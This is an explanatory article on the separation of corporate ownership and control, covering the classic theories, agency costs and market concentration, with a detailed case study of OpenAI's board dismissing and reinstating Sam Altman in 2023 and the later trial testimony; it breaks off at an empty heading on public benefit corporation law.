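# Separation of ownership and control in frontier AI companies

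## What separation of ownership and control means, and why market share does not show it

Separation of ownership and control means that the people with most of the financial claim on a company do not direct it. Ownership here is a claim on the company's profits and sale value. Control is the power to choose a majority of the board or otherwise settle the company's main decisions. The owner of a corner shop normally has both, but in a large company different people often hold them. Lawyers and economists have disputed since the 1930s how great the separation is, what harm it does and who can end it.

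The dispute is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. In December 2026 they include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Alphabet, the parent of Google; Meta, the parent of Facebook; Microsoft; and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. Their leaders decide which models to train, when to release them and on what terms. Market share, a company's fraction of its industry's sales, is a common measure of corporate power. It shows how a company compares with its rivals, but not who makes decisions inside the company or who could remove that person.

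### Shareholders, directors and executives

A share is a unit of ownership that entitles the holder to a fraction of whatever the company pays out and, usually, to a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires the other executives and runs the business from day to day.

Shareholders make few decisions directly. According to Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, they generally vote on board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock. They leave other decisions to the board, which delegates most of them to executives but keeps the right to approve major initiatives, hire and dismiss top executives, and set their pay.

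A shareholder who has lost faith in a chief executive cannot dismiss that person directly. The shareholder has to persuade the directors to do it or replace enough of them to form a new majority, which takes an election and other people's votes. Control of a company therefore depends on who elects the board, who can dismiss the chief executive, and who can change the rules on either point. The power to change the rules matters because a right to elect directors is worth little if somebody else can remove it by amending the charter, the company's founding legal document.

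### Berle and Means and the five kinds of control

Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, gave the subject its modern form in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Most of the book's figures on control came from Means's article *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

Means first distinguished three roles that people often conflate in everyday speech. Owners have interests in an enterprise, controllers have powers over it, and managers act for it. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child owns it and a guardian controls it. In a corporation, Means considered the controller to be whoever had the actual power to select the board or a majority of it, either by legally controlling the votes or by pressuring those who cast them. He recognized that control occasionally bypasses the board, as when a bank dictates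 policy to a company that owes it a large debt.

He then sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance, as they stood at the end of 1929, into five kinds. The list consisted of 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies.

| Kind of control | What it rests on | Share of companies | Share of their assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | One person or small group holds nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |
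| Majority | One person or small group holds more than half | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | An arrangement that gives a majority of votes without a majority of the stock | 21% | 22% |
| Minority | A block large enough to attract the other votes needed | 23% | 14% |
| Management | No block is large enough to dominate, so executives choose the board | 44% | 58% |
| In receivership | A court-appointed receiver | 1% | negligible |

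*Ultimate control of the 200 largest US non-financial companies at the end of 1929, from Means.*

Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, so the same people owned and controlled it. Ownership and control begin to separate under majority control, where a person or group holds most of the shares but not all of them. The majority holder keeps nearly all the powers of a sole owner. Means observed that for the remaining shareholders, who lose nearly all their powers, ownership is already almost completely separated from control.

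Legal devices let people control companies with far smaller stakes. In a pyramid, a person who owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of another controls the second with little more than a quarter of the investment in it, and each further layer halves the fraction again. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight major railroads, with assets of more than $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million. Companies could also issue stock without votes. Four-fifths of the common stock that the car maker Dodge Brothers issued in 1925 carried no vote for directors, so the investment bank Dillon Read controlled the $130 million company through shares that had cost less than $2.25 million.

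A variant gave some shares extra votes. The utility group Cities Service sold one firm a million preferred shares at a dollar each. Each preferred share had a full vote, while each common share had a twentieth of a vote. The million shares carried 27 per cent of the votes, enough for practical control of about $1 billion in assets because the other votes were spread among thousands of small holders. The voting trust went further. Shareholders handed their votes to trustees, who might own nothing, and kept only the right to dividends. Means thought this was the most complete separation, but he also saw a merit in it, because the trustees hold control openly and accept definite duties, while other controllers may never have publicly acknowledged their control.

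Minority and management control have no such legal basis. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana and had long controlled the company in practice. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused, and the board backed him. Rockefeller had to campaign for other shareholders' votes in 1929, at considerable expense, and won. Means put the border between minority and management control at about this point, and doubted whether a less famous man could have won with the same stake.

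In the Pennsylvania Railroad, by contrast, the largest holder owned 0.34 per cent of the stock and the twenty largest together owned 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent. Management controlled such a company through its elections. A small holder could abstain or sign a proxy, which let someone else cast the vote, and the existing management picked the people who received the proxies. Managers could thus choose the directors who were supposed to supervise them. Means called the result a self-perpetuating body and said its nearest parallel was the papacy, where popes appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope.

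### How common dispersed ownership is

Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and used newspaper reports and what he called "street knowledge" for others. He drew the line between minority and management control at roughly a 20 per cent holding, and where two groups shared control he counted half a company for each. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, add that only 21 companies in the management group met the book's clear test, which was that no shareholder held 20 per cent of the votes. Means put the others in the group by presumption, or because their largest shareholder was itself a company under management control.

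Later counts depended on how control was defined. The federal Temporary National Economic Committee studied the 200 largest companies of 1938 and found no centre of control in only 61. In 1945 the economist Robert Gordon re-examined the same data. He removed subsidiaries, which left 176 companies, and noticed that many supposed controlling groups were two or more families with separate holdings. He concluded that compact groups probably controlled fewer than a third of the 176 through their own shares. Robert Larner, using a 10 per cent threshold for control, found no controlling holder in 169 of the 200 largest companies of 1963.

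Clifford Holderness challenged this picture in a 2009 paper, arguing that most public companies in the United States have large shareholders and that American ownership is about as concentrated as ownership elsewhere. Cheffins and Bank, responding to an earlier draft, say he overstates how common such holdings are, but they accept that the country never saw a wholesale separation of ownership from control. Part of the disagreement may come from the samples, since Berle and Means counted only the largest companies and Holderness looked at listed companies more broadly.

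The evidence from abroad is harder to dispute. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) summarizes a 1999 comparison of countries by Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, which found that companies with scattered owners and powerful managers were the exception in continental Europe, Latin America, Asia and Africa. A family or other large shareholder usually controlled the company, and pyramids and multiple classes of stock gave it more control than its financial stake alone would have. Even among the largest American companies, founders and their descendants often kept substantial holdings.

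This correction matters for young technology companies, where founders are still present, but it does not eliminate the separation of ownership and control. Outside investors can lack control because nobody has a large stake and the executives choose the board, or because a controlling shareholder (a person or group) has enough votes to decide shareholder questions alone. Investors might gain control in the first case by organising better, but in the second they would still be outvoted.

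### Votes and power

Suppose one shareholder has 50.1 per cent of a company's votes and thousands of others have the remaining 49.9 per cent. The large shareholder decides every question that needs a simple majority, even if all the others vote the other way. Raising its share of the votes to 90 per cent would add nothing to its power over those questions.

When a shareholder has less than half the votes, its share does not measure its power, which also depends on who else votes and with whom. If shareholders cast only 80 per cent of the available votes, a holder of 40.1 per cent has a majority of those cast. If three holders have 49, 49 and 2 per cent, any two of them make a majority, so the holder of 2 per cent is as useful an ally as either of the others.

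The company's rules can limit the majority holder's control in this example. Means noted that amending the charter or closing the business may take more than a simple majority. If two-thirds is required, a holder of 50.1 per cent is 16.6 points short, and the other shareholders can block the decision. Some companies let a minority of shareholders elect a minority of the directors, which at least lets those directors hear what the board is doing. A determined minority can also go to court. A claim of "majority control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decisions need only a simple majority.

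A controller's share of the votes also does not show how much money the controller has at stake. The gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the equity is called the wedge. It was large at Cities Service, where an investment equal to a tenth of one per cent of the assets carried 27 per cent of the votes. Dual-class shares, which Meta and Alphabet use, are the familiar modern way to create a wedge, and Anthropic's founders' share is a newer one.

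### Agency costs

For forty years, Berle and Means's successors mostly asked how law could protect shareholders. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyzed the separation as a problem of contracts and prices. It defined an agency relationship as one in which a principal engages an agent to act on its behalf and delegates some decisions to the agent. Shareholders are the principals and executives are their agents. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make choices the principal would not.

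Agency costs are the sum of three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, such as audits and budget rules. The agent spends money on bonding, which means guarantees of good conduct, such as a contractual limit on the agent's own powers. The residual loss is whatever loss remains after both efforts.

In the model, a founder sells part of a company. As sole owner, the founder bears the full cost of any personal benefit the company provides, such as a grand office or a contract for a friend. After selling 5 per cent, the founder bears only 95 cents of each dollar spent on such benefits, and will keep spending until the last dollar spent is worth only 95 cents to him. The smaller his remaining stake, the less of each dollar he pays himself.

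Jensen and Meckling then asked who bears the loss. Let α be the fraction the founder keeps, and V′ the value of the company once buyers have allowed for the founder's changed behaviour. Informed buyers will pay only (1 − α)V′ for their shares, so the founder's wealth after the sale is (1 − α)V′ + αV′, which equals V′. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under a sole owner and $90 million after the owner has sold 40 per cent. The buyers pay $36 million and the founder's remaining shares are worth $54 million, so the founder bears the whole $10 million loss. Founders therefore have a reason to accept monitoring, because it raises the price at which they can sell.

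This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Buyers must predict the founder's conduct without bias. The model also makes all outside shares non-voting and ignores the value of the right to hire and fire the manager. It therefore explains how investors price a conflict of interest, but not who would win one. People who are affected by the company's decisions but neither buy shares nor sign contracts have no price to adjust.

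Writers have also meant different things by agency problems. Ma and Shleifer distinguish low effort, perks, growth for its own sake, and self-dealing, in which insiders transfer the company's wealth to themselves. Each calls for a different remedy. A modest stake may be enough to make a chief executive give up a useless acquisition, because the prestige is worth only a few cents to them for each dollar spent. An executive who diverts a dollar gains the whole dollar, so only a very large stake or the law will deter this. Berle and Means feared self-dealing most and looked to the law, while Jensen and Meckling modelled perks and looked to incentives and monitoring.

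Economists also dispute the size of the problem. Michael Jensen and Kevin J. Murphy argued in 1990 that American chief executives had weak incentives because they owned so little of their companies. Ma and Shleifer counter with the example of a chief executive whose only wealth is a 5 per cent stake in a $1 billion company. A worthless $100 million project would cost this person $5 million, a tenth of their wealth, and few people would pay that much to run a larger company. This argument is weaker for someone who believes in the project, or who cares more about shaping a technology than about getting rich.

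### Who proposes, who approves and who knows

Agency costs explain why owners might want a check on executives. To study how organisations build one, Fama and Jensen divided decisions into four steps: initiation (proposing the decision), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the result). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together called decision management. They called ratification and monitoring decision control.

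They hypothesised that when the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations survive by giving decision control to someone else. A sole proprietor can do all four jobs because the proprietor's own money is at risk. A large company with scattered shareholders needs a board at the top, with power to approve major plans and dismiss the executives who propose them. They argued that the same held for large professional partnerships, mutual funds and non-profit organisations, which also have boards of some kind.

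By this argument, if a chief executive proposes a new model release, approves it, and chooses the directors who will judge how it went, decision management and decision control have merged, whatever the company's organisation chart looks like. Fama and Jensen were fairly relaxed about dominant chief executives. They expected most to dominate by working well with the company's controls, and noted that the financial press regularly reported boards removing executives who had seemed unassailable. They also thought it natural for managers to nominate outside directors, since managers know what expertise the board lacks. Means had described much the same practice, but as managers choosing their own successors. The main question is whether outside directors care more about their reputation as supervisors or about the goodwill of the people who nominated them.

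Even an independent board may approve whatever proposals it receives. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They noted that shareholders commonly have limited control over directors, that directors may be under the sway of top executives, and that those executives often approve divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

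Their model has a principal with the formal right to choose a project and an agent who investigates the options. The principal has probability E of learning enough to judge them, and the agent has probability e. The principal picks her favourite project if she is informed and otherwise accepts an informed agent's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If B is the principal's gain from her favourite project and c is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite, her expected gain is E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B, minus her cost of becoming informed.

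If a board can judge one proposal in five (E = 0.2) and its executives know their subject nine times in ten (e = 0.9), the board makes its own choice in 20 per cent of cases and accepts the executives' choice in 72 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither side knows enough to choose, and nothing happens. The board has all the formal authority in every case. How worrying this is depends on c, because the board loses little by deferring if directors and executives want nearly the same thing.

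Real authority shifts downwards when a superior has too many matters to oversee or too little time to investigate each one. It also shifts downwards when ownership is divided among many principals, because each gains less from stepping in. Aghion and Tirole saw a benefit in this shift as well as a loss. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to search for good projects, so a board that second-guesses everything will receive fewer good ideas. For part-time directors who must judge a technical claim about an AI model in the week before its launch, the low value of E is likely to be a larger problem than discouraging initiative. Real authority may also lie below the chief executive, with the researchers who understand the model best.

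### Discipline from outside the company

Many economists answer that managers face plenty of discipline even when shareholders are passive. Wasteful companies lose customers to better-run rivals. Lenders write conditions into loans and can force a defaulting company into bankruptcy. If the share price sinks far enough, a bidder can buy a majority of the shares and replace the board. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost their independence in the 1980s takeover boom. Jensen argued in 1986 that debt was also useful because interest payments force managers to hand over cash they might otherwise spend on unprofitable growth.

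These pressures are real, but each depends on particular conditions. In the 1980s, managers adopted legal defences against takeovers. No bidder can take over a company by buying shares if one holder has most of the votes and will not sell. Fama and Jensen described the takeover market as specific to companies with freely tradable shares, so it puts no pressure on a non-profit board and only weak pressure on a privately held company. Lenders have little influence over a company that borrows little. The need to raise fresh capital may be a stronger check on AI developers, because their models are expensive to train and run. But Berle and Means thought in 1932 that this check was insufficient on its own, and it is weaker still when investors will buy shares with few or no votes.

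Competition in product markets links control to market share, but Jensen and Meckling were sceptical of this mechanism. Competition removes a badly governed company only if its rivals are better governed, so if all the companies have the same agency costs, they all survive. Jensen and Meckling also denied that monopoly makes agency costs worse, because a monopoly's owners gain as much from stopping a dollar of waste as any other company's owners. They argued that agency costs depend on how hard managers are to monitor and replace, not on market structure.

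This literature is also hard to apply to AI because "discipline" in it means pressure to raise the company's value for shareholders. Jensen and Meckling listed charitable donations, along with office furnishings, among the comforts that managers buy with other people's money. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who delayed a profitable model for public safety would be creating an agency cost. Market pressure that discourages waste may also discourage such a delay, so evidence that investors or competitors constrain a company's leaders does not by itself show that anyone holds them to a public purpose.

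### What market share measures

Competition authorities often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. It runs from near zero, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market of three firms with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of sales has an index of 1,600 + 1,225 + 625, or 3,450.

Firms with these market shares could be controlled in very different ways. Each could have a founder with a majority of the votes, whom no board can remove, or an independent board that reviews its chief executive every year and has dismissed one before. The index would be 3,450 in either case, because it is calculated only from market shares. A founder with a majority of the votes would also keep the same control if the firm's share of the market fell from 40 per cent to 20.

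Means treated the concentration of corporate assets and the control of companies as separate questions. He found that his 200 companies held about 48 per cent of the assets of all American corporations outside finance. For his table of five kinds of control, he needed different evidence: shareholder lists, charters and reports of proxy fights. Berle and Means also worried about concentration. In closing passages that Tsuk quotes in *From Pluralism to Individualism*, they wrote that corporate power "can compete on equal terms with the modern state".

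Market share measures how buyers divide their purchases among sellers. It is a starting point for judging how easily customers could switch and how freely a seller can set its prices. It also gives a rough idea of a company's reach, because a poor decision at a firm with 40 per cent of the market affects more customers than the same decision at a firm with 4 per cent. For AI companies, however, it is an incomplete measure of reach, because a model that a developer trains and uses only internally has no sales and so no market share, however capable it is.

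An analyst also has to know who controls each firm to calculate the index correctly. If one person controls both the 40 per cent firm and the 35 per cent firm through separate companies, the two should be counted as one, which gives 75² + 25², or 6,250. Counting them separately still gives 3,450.

Market share probably matters most where a company's internal checks are weakest. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1964 that when competition weakens, a firm has more choices and its managers' preferences have more influence. Jensen and Meckling replied that owners would monitor a monopolist as closely as any other firm, but this assumes that owners can act on what they find. If a controlling shareholder or a self-perpetuating board protects the leadership from other investors, customers' ability to leave may be one of the few remaining constraints, and a rising market share is then a sign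 that this constraint is weakening.

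## OpenAI in November 2023: a board that dismissed its chief executive and could not make it last

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders. On 21 November it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors had full legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but within five days they gave way to people who had no vote. No shareholder had the votes to overrule the board, and no court intervened. Customers played no part either; in a message OpenAI later published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single one.

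### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation funded by donations, with no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to its stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Donations could not pay for the computing power this needed. In the post *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and only directors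 without them could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain of control. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company that acted as general partner of the capped-profit partnership. A general partner runs the business while the other partners supply money. That company also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. The nonprofit therefore controlled every layer, although the three scholars inferred from a tax filing that its financial interest in the partnership was 50 per cent or less. The voting trust, whose trustees could control a company without owning any of it, is the closest to this arrangement of the devices Means described in 1931.

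Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, as Fortune (2023) reported that week, and it could not vote directors out. It also had little ground to complain of lost profits, because the investment agreement stated that the company might never make any and advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". According to Aprill and colleagues, the directors owed their duties to the charitable purpose, and Delaware's attorney general was the official most directly able to enforce them.

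By November 2023 departures had reduced the board to six people. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The three outsiders, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the outsiders made a majority of four.

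### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work (OpenAI, 2023, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*). It gave no other reason and no example. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. Brockman quit the same day, and three senior researchers followed, according to a report that SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had about a minute's notice of the announcement, according to an Axios account that Fortune repeated.

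Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to resign and restore Altman. Instead, the directors replaced Murati after two days with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. By Monday, Altman and Brockman had jobs at Microsoft (Meyer 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). PYMNTS reported that Shear promised to investigate how the board had handled the dismissal.

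That Monday the staff sent the board a letter. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced its demands that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. If the board refused, the signers "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under the two men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. The letter had more than 500 signatures when InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* appeared. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times's *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, was among the signers.

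Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, cites a press report that outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering marking the company's equity down to zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier valuation had risen to about $2.8 million.

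The settlement gave the staff most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The old directors won some concessions too. Neither Altman nor Brockman sat on the new board at first, and the board promised an independent review. The three researchers who had resigned came back, and OpenAI lost no employees, according to Altman.

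### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

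WilmerHale found that the public statement of 17 November accurately described the directors' reasons, but it criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable and for failing to warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

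Taylor and Summers, who oversaw this review, had both joined the board through the settlement that restored Altman. On the day of the review's release, the board returned Altman to his seat and added three new directors. Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, which Techlife News quoted in *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

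### What witnesses said under oath

The directors' fuller account came out in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. In the lawsuit, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Several witnesses had an interest in how people saw these events. Sutskever, for example, testified that his OpenAI holding was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to CTech.

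Sutskever gave the most detail in an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he spoke to the outside directors, they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He recommended dismissing Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

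The memo's evidence was largely second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about this and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not spoken to others the memo named as witnesses either, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about contacting them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but denied having learned facts that changed his view. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

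In her testimony about oversight, Toner cited Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to the board, his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two of his own executives. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reprinted these remarks. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little.

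McCauley testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, she also described growing doubts that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Her testimony qualifies WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal, because even if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind, they may have feared that they would not hear about one.

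Murati's evidence does not fully support either side. She said that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. She also said that she had wanted him to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and had thought the company "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as The Standard reported in *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. While Altman was out of office, he texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she answered "Sam this is very bad", according to trial exhibits reported by Fortune (2026). The directors had relied on Murati for much of their evidence and had made her interim chief executive, but she did not want Altman removed.

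Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed it. The other directors were more favourable, and he recalled that Toner was the most favourable. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

### Why a complete legal power failed

The directors could remove Altman as chief executive and as a board member, but they could not order OpenAI's 770 employees to work for his successor. OpenAI depended mostly on those employees and on Microsoft's computers and money to build advanced models. Altman had said in an interview earlier that year that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

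A threat by hundreds of employees to resign is usually weak, because each of them would have to find a new job and might be the only one to leave. Microsoft's offer removed both difficulties. It promised everyone a job under the same leaders, so an employee who expected the others to move had little reason to stay. Employees could then see from the signatures what the others were likely to do. McCauley testified that directors also heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

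The threat mattered even to a director who cared nothing about money, because the staff could have left and continued much the same work at Microsoft, which no charity controlled. At trial, Nadella described Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology and said his responsibility was to his own shareholders, as Piedmont Exedra reported in *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

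Suppose a director scores the outcome for the mission at 100 if the staff remain under a new chief executive, 60 if Altman returns, and 10 if the staff leave for Microsoft. Let p be the probability that they leave if the board refuses to reinstate him. Refusing then has an expected score of 10p + 100(1 − p), which exceeds 60 only if p is below about 44 per cent. Because 97 per cent of employees had signed the letter, p looked much higher than that, even though they wrote only that they "may" resign. A director who thought Altman's return worse than the loss of the staff would have refused at any value of p.

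The directors and executives argued about this. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the substance of the remark under oath and attributed it to Toner. He thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He told the jury that he had reversed his vote because he feared for the company's survival, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary".

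Aghion and Tirole argued that real authority depends on information, which OpenAI's directors had little of. But in their model an informed agent can only propose a project for the principal to accept or refuse, whereas OpenAI's executives and staff could also leave and take the project elsewhere.

### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

The Harvard Law Review chapter treats the episode as a case of "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. They imagined a bidder who offers shareholders a premium and plans to raise profits by making the company "dirty", for example by polluting more. Suppose a shareholder stands to gain $500 by selling but would give up $10,000 to keep the company clean. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. If her shares have a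 one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, she counts the harm as only $10, so she sells, and other shareholders reason the same way. Boards that foresee such a bid make the company dirty first to keep their posts. Hart and Zingales added that many directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

Their remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders: protective clauses in the charter, shares with extra votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had gone about as far in this direction as a company can. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. A start-up that cannot pay enough cash for scarce talent and computing power pays with equity, and so creates what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who have a large claim on future profits and who, unlike ordinary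 shareholders, can cripple the company by leaving.

According to the chapter, equity also makes employees more willing to accept risk for a chance of a much larger gain, whereas staff who live on a salary prefer a stable employer. Paying staff in shares that depend on safety results would probably not work well, according to the chapter, because such awards typically run for three years while some dangers may take decades to appear, and because whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay. Another proposal is to raise money through debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission. This would let a company pay staff and suppliers in cash, but few lenders may want such debt.

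Later events at OpenAI are consistent with drift. The company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under control, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI also dissolved her team that year and that the company had become more focused on products.

The staff letter is weaker evidence for the thesis than it first appears. Campbell told the jury that she signed it because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, according to a court report carried by Sarkari Forms. She thought Microsoft was even less likely to care about safety. Sutskever, who held a large stake, testified that he had not been worried about losing it that Saturday. Both had reasons to describe their motives favourably. But by the chapter's own reasoning, salaried staff want stability above all, so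 they too would have opposed a sudden dismissal that threatened to break up the company. And because only 23 employees did not sign, comparing those with large and small holdings could reveal little about their motives.

The thesis therefore explains where the power to reverse the board came from better than why people used it. Equity gave many employees a reason to want Altman back, but they could have forced the same result out of loyalty, fear for their jobs or distrust of directors who would not explain their decision.

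### Poor preparation, poor communication or a wrong decision

Much of the evidence suggests that the board prepared poorly. The directors had not checked the memo's claims or heard Altman's side, and they had no successor who was willing to uphold the dismissal. They had also misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

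Poor communication made this worse. Employees complained that the board gave no evidence for its allegations, and Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, still asked for a fuller explanation. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" on the alleged lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to Askhoma's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The directors gave the people whose support they needed only one sentence about candour, while Altman's side offered a simple account of the dismissal as a coup.

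Others think the decision itself was the mistake. WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal gives this view only limited support, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, though he was assuming Musk's side would prove its facts. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, fault the directors for doing too much. Murati's position seems the hardest to reject. She thought many of the complaints were justified but still believed the company needed Altman.

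These explanations are compatible with amoral drift, because preparation matters most when other people can defeat a decision by leaving. In the example above, a board that had shown its evidence and presented a trusted successor might have brought p below 44 per cent. The Harvard chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. One hurried dismissal is far too little evidence for its suggestion that drift "may still be inevitable", because it doesn't show how OpenAI's staff would have responded to documented findings and a successor they respected.

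Preparation would also have been risky, because any interview or call to Microsoft could have alerted Altman, who might then have rallied support before the vote. Only four of the six directors supported the dismissal, the minimum for a majority, and that majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. If a friend of Altman had replaced her, the board would have lacked the majority to dismiss him.

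A more experienced board might have managed this by hiring its own lawyers, asking them to interview the witnesses in confidence, and suspending Altman while they worked. OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power, so the board would have had to win over Nadella before the announcement or find another supplier afterward.

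## Public benefit corporation law: what it asks of directors and who can enforce it

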